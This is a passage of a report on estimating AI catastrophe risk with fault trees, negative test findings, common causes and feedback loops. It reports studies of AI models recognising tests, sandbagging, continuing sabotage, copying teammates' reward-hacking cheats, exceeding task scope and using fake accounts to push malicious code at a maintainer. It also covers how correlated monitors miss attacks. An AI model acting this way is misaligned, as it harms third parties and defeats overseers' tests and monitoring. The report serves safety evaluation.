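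The result also depends on the starting probability. An evaluator who began with 0.9 for K would end with 0.64 after the same test and would put sabotage at 1.9%, which is higher than the first evaluator's figure before the test. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of updating a main advantage of Bayesian networks, because analysts can use it to revise a risk estimate as benchmark scores, red-team results and incidents come in.

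### No occurrences in *n* runs

To test whether a system misbehaves, evaluators usually run it many times and count. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%. A system exactly at the bound has a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in the same number of further runs. A thousand clean runs should therefore not reassure a company that will use the system a thousand times a day.

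Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, break loss of control into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring. They compare their scores for these factors with how often models fail in 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 cases. A model that never fails in a scenario's 20 cases could still have a 14% failure rate in that scenario. (The 3/*n* rule gives 15%, because it is slightly too high when *n* is small.) If all 400 cases were independent, a model with no failures would have an upper bound on its failure rate below 1%. But the cases within a scenario differ only in surface details, so they are worth far fewer than 400 independent runs for predicting what the model would do in a new scenario.

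The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Suppose a system does damage only when nobody watches (D), and the evaluators watch every run. A million clean runs would be no evidence of what it does unwatched. An OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, gives three reasons why test results may not match deployment: the tests cover too little, their inputs are unrepresentative, and models sometimes infer that someone is testing them. It proposes starting from real conversations in a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. This should help with ordinary use but is less likely to help with rare situations absent from those conversations.

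A mismatch between testing and real use can also make a system look less safe than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use.

### Weak elicitation, incomplete searches and later tools

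Evaluators can miss a capability by not trying hard enough to bring it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual caps on an AI agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A failure under such a cap is evidence about what the system can do on that budget, and someone who spends more money or time may get further.

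The search through the results can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The company found three incidents, then discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but even a search that misses half of all incidents would find all four one time in sixteen. The unknown incidents may also be harder to find than the known ones.

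A correct negative finding can go out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, in May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and Anthropic had launched the original version only a month earlier. Better tools can also make a negative finding outdated, even if the model hasn't changed, so the finding should include the model's version, its tools and the date.

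### Models that recognise the test

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, October 2026). In each, a model worked on a hacking exercise and could attack uninvolved third parties.

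| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
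| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's is better evidence of a safe disposition. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack where the job is easier. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

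Changing only what the model believes about the test can separate the two explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

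Hsu and Arnesen found that just telling a model about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Giving the correct purpose and giving an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. The two experiments may be compatible, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" comes close to stating the purpose.

Other measurements from 2026 show how often models recognise tests, but not how this affects the results. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of the test shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and without that nobody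 can work out a miss rate. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models can also recognise tests, and gave one of them, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60% for this ability.

### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This undermines the calculation for K, because the 20% miss rate is an average and the misses may be concentrated in the most dangerous systems. A system with a harmful aim (A) that understands its situation (W) has a motive to fail the test and the means to do so convincingly.

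Suppose the test misses 90% of the capable systems of this kind and 16% of all other capable systems. The average miss rate is still about 20%, and a negative finding still lowers K to 0.17. But the test is now almost useless for ruling out sabotage. The probability of sabotage falls only from 1.5% to 1.4%, because so many of the capable systems it misses are hostile.

To measure the miss rate for such systems, evaluators need models that they know are hiding an ability. AISI has used an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that underperform on purpose and another tries to identify them, to evaluate ten methods of detection. The results of such a game transfer to a real system only if it hides its abilities in a similar way. (Repeating a test is also no cure if the same cause makes every repetition fail.)

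### Capabilities and dispositions

A single success at a task, such as corrupting a code base and its backups, proves that a system can do it, however many times it failed before. The main exception is cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Failures are much weaker evidence, because they show only that the system did not succeed under the conditions tested.

A disposition is harder to establish or rule out because it varies with the context. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's original tests. In 60% of the simulated scenarios, the model tried to deliver malicious code. These figures count different behaviors in different settings, so neither is an overall rate of misbehavior for Mythos 5.

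Asking the model does not settle the matter. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have reported a negative finding.

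A test's starting point can also affect its result. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. Later that month, AISI published results from tests that started models partway through sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The two studies used different models, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. But a model that never begins sabotage might still continue it, for instance after taking over a task from another system.

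Evaluators also have to be clear about which disposition they are testing. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, not pursuing some other goal. If so, a report that the model had no harmful aim of its own could have been correct, and the model would still have attacked a stranger's software. A company worried about such behaviour should reword A to include a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

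### A trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology shows what a careful negative finding can and cannot establish. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

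Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with anything from AI models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they observed without AI models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If someone had thought it equally likely that the models double the odds and that they make no difference, a non-significant result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%, assuming a 5% false alarm rate.

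Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, people with AI models were more likely to reach the step. In a post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but not against a small one.

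The prerequisite is that *help from an AI model enables a novice to complete laboratory steps that the novice would otherwise fail*. The trial did not test whether the models know enough biology, and they already do well on written benchmarks. It also did not show that novices cannot do the work, since five people managed the core tasks with the internet alone. In a threat scenario that requires someone with laboratory skills, AI assistance is only one input of an OR gate. Even if it certainly did not help novices, the routes that rely on trained scientists, or on novices who succeed without it, would remain open. However, completing the separate tasks is not the same as completing a whole project, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the steps.

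The finding applies to the leading models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result does not depend on filters that a determined user might get around. The trial was weaker on elicitation, since participants had four hours of training in using AI models and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, the participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences in the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. To rely on the trial for a model released in December 2026, a company would need evidence that the new model helps novices no more than its predecessors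 did, or a new trial with enough participants to detect a difference.

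## Prerequisites that appear together: common causes

The 1.5% estimate for sabotage assumed that the six prerequisites are independent. An error in that assumption can matter more than an error in any single probability. Suppose a scenario needs six events, each with a probability of 0.3. If the events are independent, the chance of all six is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. If they always occur together, it is 0.3, about 400 times as high.

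In the sabotage tree, the three capabilities are the likeliest to go together. Suppose a system can act unnoticed (S) only if it can carry out long tasks (K), and can carry out long tasks only if it understands its situation (W). The individual probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Any system with S now has K and W as well, so all three hold with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.06. There is a further probability of 0.3 that the system has K without S, in which case it can do damage only if nobody watches (D). Something directs the system towards harm with a probability of 0.145, as before:

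P(T) = (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1) × 0.145 = 0.033

The chance of sabotage rises from 1.5% to 3.3%, although none of the individual probabilities has changed.

Dependence can also make sabotage less likely. If somebody watches every system that can carry out long tasks, K and D never occur together, and the chance of sabotage falls to 0.9% with the other events independent. When a gate's inputs tend to coincide, the output of an AND gate becomes more likely, whereas the output of an OR gate becomes less likely because two routes that are available only at the same time give a saboteur no more chances than one.

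### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers often install spare parts, such as two pumps where one would do. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several of these parts. The pumps may share a design flaw, stand in a room that floods, or depend on a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

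A shared manufacturer or mechanic is easier to miss than a shared power supply, because it seldom has its own box in the fault tree. The NRC therefore advises analysts to identify groups of components with a high potential for common-cause failure. The members of a group are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the share of each part's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each of *n* parts fails with probability *q*, then approximately:

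P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time. Two independent pumps would fail together once in 10,000 times. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each pump's failures (β = 0.1), they fail together about once in 900 times. A third pump hardly helps, because the shared cause still disables all three about once in 1,000 times. PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* leaves multiple independent failures out of the calculation because they contribute so little.

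The model assumes that the shared cause always disables every part in the group, which is often too pessimistic. The NRC warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure and can distort decisions.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some software designers hoped to avoid shared flaws by having several people write the same program separately and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. To test this, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

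Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests. At these failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

The students made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The programmers worked separately, but their mistakes were not independent because they were all working on the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of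 independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Their results also show a weakness of the beta-factor model. Under that model, a shared cause would have made all 27 versions fail together, but this never happened, and in 551 of the 1,255 tests exactly two versions failed. The model therefore overestimates how often all the parts fail together and leaves out causes that affect only some of them.

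Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. Changing the language often made no difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed in exactly the same tests.

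Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Discarding it would have reduced the average for the remaining programs to 173. However, Ron and colleagues needed a reference version to identify the worst program, and voting doesn't require one.

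### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

An analyst who knows the individual probabilities but not how the events depend on each other can still calculate limits, known as Fréchet bounds:

- All of *n* events occur: at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smallest pᵢ.
- At least one occurs: at least the largest pᵢ, and at most p₁ + … + pₙ, or 1 if that is smaller.

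In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply these limits to AI models that check claims. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the limits allow the share that both accept to be anywhere from 0 to 5%. If their errors are independent, that share is 0.5%.

For the sabotage tree, the limits on the chance of sabotage are 0 and 15%. The upper limit is the sum of the probabilities in the path set {A, M}, where A is a harmful aim and M is a person who misdirects the system. The chance of sabotage reaches this limit if A and M never occur together and occur only in systems that can carry out long tasks and get past any supervision. The range is wide, but no common cause can push the chance of sabotage above 15% if the individual probabilities are right.

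The lower limit is useful when prerequisites are likely. Two events that each have a probability of 0.9 must occur together at least 80% of the time. An analyst who expects both cannot dismiss their combination as unlikely on the grounds that they are unrelated.

### Whether AI capabilities rise together

The number of possible relationships between events grows faster than the number of events. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45. The six events in the sabotage tree form 15. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". They expect a model that is useful for creating malware to be useful for evading detection too. If an analyst puts malware creation and evasion under an AND gate as separate steps and multiplies their probabilities, the attack will look less likely than it is.

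Jackson and colleagues give no measurements to support this expectation, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's analysis, which attributes benchmark scores largely to one general capability. However, such a factor partly reflects the gap between old, weak models and new, strong ones. Evaluators usually assess one new system, and they may already have a good idea of its general strength. Among systems of similar strength, a high score on long tasks might be a poor predictor of stealth.

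Whether K, S and W are independent therefore depends on why the evaluators are uncertain. If they do not know how strong the system is overall, the three capabilities will probably be all present or all absent. If they know its overall strength but are unsure about particular skills, independence is a more reasonable assumption.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, which helps only if the checker notices what the first model got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, and so were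 accurate models from different companies.

This figure describes how similar the wrong answers are, not how often both models are wrong. The difference matters for a pair of monitors, because an attack gets through if both miss it, even if for different reasons. Shared wrong answers are most harmful when people treat agreement as evidence of truth. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

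Voting among many models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were independent and each right only 75% of the time, their majority answer would be right about 98% of the time.

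Using models from different developers is an obvious precaution. To work out how much it helps, Gorbett and colleagues use a formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each miss 10% of false claims would both miss 1% if their errors were independent. They would both miss 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% if the correlation were 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. The measured rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and only slightly lower, at 8.9%, across them. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more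 than choosing one from a different company.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes a similar view of models that write and test software. It cites a finding that combining models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would predict, and it recommends remeasuring the correlation between failures whenever a model changes. Different developers train on overlapping public data, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will fail differently.

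### Agents that take up cheating from teammates

A shared cause can also arise after deployment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could write correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the shared record listed as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

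Suppose four agents each cheat 7% of the time when tested alone. If they acted independently, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 times. But if the first agent cheats, the record accepts its work, and each of the other three cheats 94% of the time after seeing it, the chance that all four cheat is roughly 0.07 × 0.94³, or 6%. The test of a single agent, though accurate, was therefore of little use for predicting what a team would do.

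The instructions were another common cause. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record also cheated.

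Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread, from 30% of agents after three rounds to 12%. (Cheating that spreads from round to round is also a feedback loop.)

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid notes that in another team's experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may change with the task.

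The habit mostly stayed within a single conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore remove much of this common cause.

Vaid's results are a good reason not to treat several agents' dispositions as independent events when the agents can read each other's work. However, passing a faulty test is very different from sabotage, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

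### What shared causes do to negative findings

When capabilities go together, the true absence of one is more informative about the others. In the nested version of the sabotage example, a system that lacks an understanding of its situation (W) also cannot carry out long tasks (K) or act unnoticed (S). {W} alone is then a path set, so the absence of W rules out sabotage even where nobody watches. If the capabilities were independent, evaluators would also have to show that somebody watches the work.

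Evaluators only have negative findings, though, and their tests can miss K for a shared reason too. Three tests may use the same poor tools or the same AI grader, or the system may recognise all three as tests. Suppose each test misses K in 10% of the systems that have it and never finds K in a system that lacks it, and the prior probability of K is 0.5. In the table, the beta factor is the share of misses that have a common cause.

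| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All three tests miss a capable system | K after three negative findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the three findings provide no more evidence than one. Even with a β of 0.2, the common cause makes all three tests miss 2% of capable systems, and ten tests of the same kind would not do noticeably better. Evaluators would learn more from a test that does not share the weakness. For example, if the three tests all depend on the system trying its best, evaluators could look for signs of the ability in its ordinary work.

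Engineers might calculate β for pumps from failure records, but nobody has such records for AI tests. Evaluators could estimate it by running all their tests on models whose abilities they know, including some that hide those abilities, and counting how often the tests miss abilities in the same model. For AI graders, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that does not require knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check cannot detect a shared error when both models accept only the false claim.

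A system with capabilities K, S and W could hide all three by sandbagging, so tests that find them all absent do not necessarily confirm each other.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers who doubt that any one technique can make AI safe often rely on several, an approach called *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but still 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

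To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. They are learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

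- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- Training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The last two of the three techniques are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, so a company that combined all three would have much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

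Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only condition that threatens both is the dangerous generalisation of good behaviour. But developers do not yet use debate to train leading models, and whether it works in practice is an open question.

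Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are uncertain. One example is iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. Their table marks it as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They define a failure mode as a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Two techniques with the same failure mode could therefore fail at different times, and only experiments would show how often they fail together.

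The advice to favour techniques that fail differently is sound even if some of the entries are wrong. Suppose a company has a technique that fails 10% of the time and can add a second. If the second fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If it fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, that chance is 2%.

### Modelling the dependence

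If an analyst can name the common cause, the simplest remedy is to add it to the tree as a basic event. For example, "the system recognises tests and hides its abilities" could appear as a cause of failure under every test. Because the event then occurs in several branches, the analyst needs a binary decision diagram or the full cut-set calculation. The tree still omits causes that nobody has thought of.

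A *Bayesian network* represents causes that make events more or less likely without determining them. Suppose the system's general strength is equally likely to be high or low, and that the three capabilities depend on it but are otherwise independent:

| Probability of | If general strength is high | If general strength is low |
|---|---|---|
| K: can carry out long tasks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| S: can act unnoticed | 0.35 | 0.05 |
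| W: understands its situation | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The averages still equal the original probabilities, but the chance of sabotage is now 2.6%, which is between the independent and nested results. If W turned out to be truly absent, the chance would fall to 0.3%, compared with 0.7% if the capabilities were independent.

This small network needs seven numbers for the capabilities instead of three, and the analyst has to guess all of them. The tables also grow quickly, since an event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling it, and see this as a strong argument for keeping models small. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops.

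Touzet and colleagues list *copulas* as another option. A copula combines separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen pattern of dependence, so the analyst does not have to specify the causes. In the most common type, each event occurs when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold, and the scores are correlated. For the six events with a probability of 0.3 each, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores gives a joint probability of about 4.4%, which is 60 times the figure for independent events. The analyst still has to choose the correlations and the type of copula. Two types with the same correlations can give different probabilities of extreme values occurring together, and there are hardly any data on AI catastrophes to help choose between them.

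An analyst who cannot justify any of these choices can still report the result under several assumptions. For the sabotage tree, the result is 1.5% if the events are independent, 3.3% if the capabilities are nested, and at most 15% however the events depend on each other. If the company would make the same decision at 15% as at 1.5%, it does not need a better model of the dependence.

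## Feedback loops and scenarios that change as they run

In a feedback loop, two events each help to bring about the other, whereas a common cause comes before the prerequisites it affects. For example, staff who trust an AI system may stop checking its work, and then nobody finds the mistakes that would reduce their trust. Many accounts of how people could lose control of AI depend on loops like this, but a standard fault tree cannot contain one.

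Ruijters and Stoelinga define a fault tree as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The definition excludes cycles because an analyst calculates a gate's output from its inputs, and the calculation cannot start if an input depends, even indirectly, on that output. Expanding the tree row by row doesn't help, because the gate keeps reappearing in its own rows. Replacing the tree with a Bayesian network doesn't help either, because Bayesian networks are also acyclic.

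### Two systems that need each other

Suppose a plant's generator needs cooling water, and the pump that supplies the water needs electricity. Let X mean that there is no electricity and Y that there is no cooling water:

X = a OR (b AND Y)

Y = c OR (d AND X)

Here a means that the generator is broken, b that it has no backup cooling, c that the pump is broken, and d that the pump has no backup power. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

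X = a OR (b AND c) OR (b AND d AND X)

If both machines work but neither has a backup, this reduces to X = X, which holds whether or not there is electricity. Both outcomes are possible, because the machines keep each other going if they are already running, but neither can start if both have stopped.

The equations therefore have two solutions:

- The *least* solution, X = a OR (b AND c), drops the self-supporting term. It assumes that the power fails only if some fault makes it fail.
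- The *greatest* solution, X = a OR (b AND c) OR (b AND d), keeps the term. It assumes that the power is off unless something other than the loop can restore it.

An analyst can find the least solution by assuming that neither system has failed, calculating X and Y, putting the results back into the equations, and repeating this until nothing changes. Starting from the assumption that both have failed gives the greatest solution.

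### How nuclear analysts break loops

Loops are common in nuclear plants. Coles and Powers (1989), in *Breaking the logic loop to complete the Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe the N Reactor at Hanford, where some of the parts that helped make steam ran on electricity generated from that steam. Jung, Yang and Ha, in *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis*, report 2,650 loops in the fault tree for one Korean plant.

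Jung and colleagues normally reduce an equation of the form X = a OR (b AND X) to its least solution, X = a. They reason that a cut set has to guarantee the failure, and b alone leaves X undecided. They make an exception for a generator that has to start during a blackout, and tell analysts to correct that loop by hand.

*How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2011) recommends, as a general rule, the least solution for a system that is already running and the greatest for one on standby. Their earlier paper, *Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment*, shows that one diesel generator can need both solutions. Its start signal comes from a control system that runs on a battery or on the generator's own power. If the battery is dead, the generator cannot start, so the self-supporting term stays. The fans that cool its room also run on its power,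 but it can start without them, so the analyst drops the self-supporting term for the fans.

Cutting a loop at a convenient point can produce incorrect cut sets. Yang, Han and Jin, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, compared this conventional method with two exact ones on a simplified plant whose water, air and power systems depend on each other. For a disturbance at the plant, the conventional method gave a cut set in which the emergency power and a backup for the water supply both fail. The exact methods also required a fault in the air system, because without it nothing in the set would have stopped the water in the first place. The conventional method therefore overstated the importance of the backup.

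Repairs complicate this further. Suppose the generator breaks while neither machine has a backup, so both stop, and engineers then repair it. The plant now has the same faults as one where nothing ever broke, but it has no electricity. *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (Porotsky, 2016) shows that with repairable faults the answer can depend on the order of past events. It also proves that the least solution is correct if there are no faults at the start, none are repaired, and the tree has only AND and OR gates.

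The same equations can describe the staff who trust an AI system. Let X mean that they trust it too much to check its work, and Y that nobody effectively watches it, which is event D in the sabotage tree. The letters now stand for:

- a: managers tell staff to trust the system.
- b: staff take a lack of reported problems as proof that it is reliable.
- c: the monitoring software breaks down.
- d: trust is enough to make staff skip the checks.

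If the software breaks down for a month, trust may grow because nobody reports any problems. By the time the software works again, staff may no longer look at its results. If so, D holds for certain, and with the original probabilities the chance of sabotage rises from 1.5% to about 7%. An evaluator arriving afterwards and using the least solution would find neither a nor c and wrongly conclude that somebody was watching.

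The greatest solution is safer for ruling out a scenario whose history is unknown. The evaluator then has to show that a and c are absent and that the loop is broken, meaning that b or d is absent too.

### The strength of a loop

Even the right solution shows only whether a loop can sustain itself. Whether its effects grow depends on the *loop gain*, which is the size of the effect that returns after one trip around the loop divided by the size of the original push. With a gain of 0.8, a push of 1 comes back as 0.8 and then 0.64, while with a gain of 1.2 each return is larger than the last.

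| Rounds | Total effect, gain 0.8 | Total effect, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 187 |
| No limit | 5 | Grows without limit |

For a constant gain g below 1, the total is 1/(1 − g). Both columns contain the same events, so a fault tree would represent them identically. Small errors in the gain also matter when it is close to 1, since a gain of 0.9 gives a total of 10 and a gain of 0.95 gives 20.

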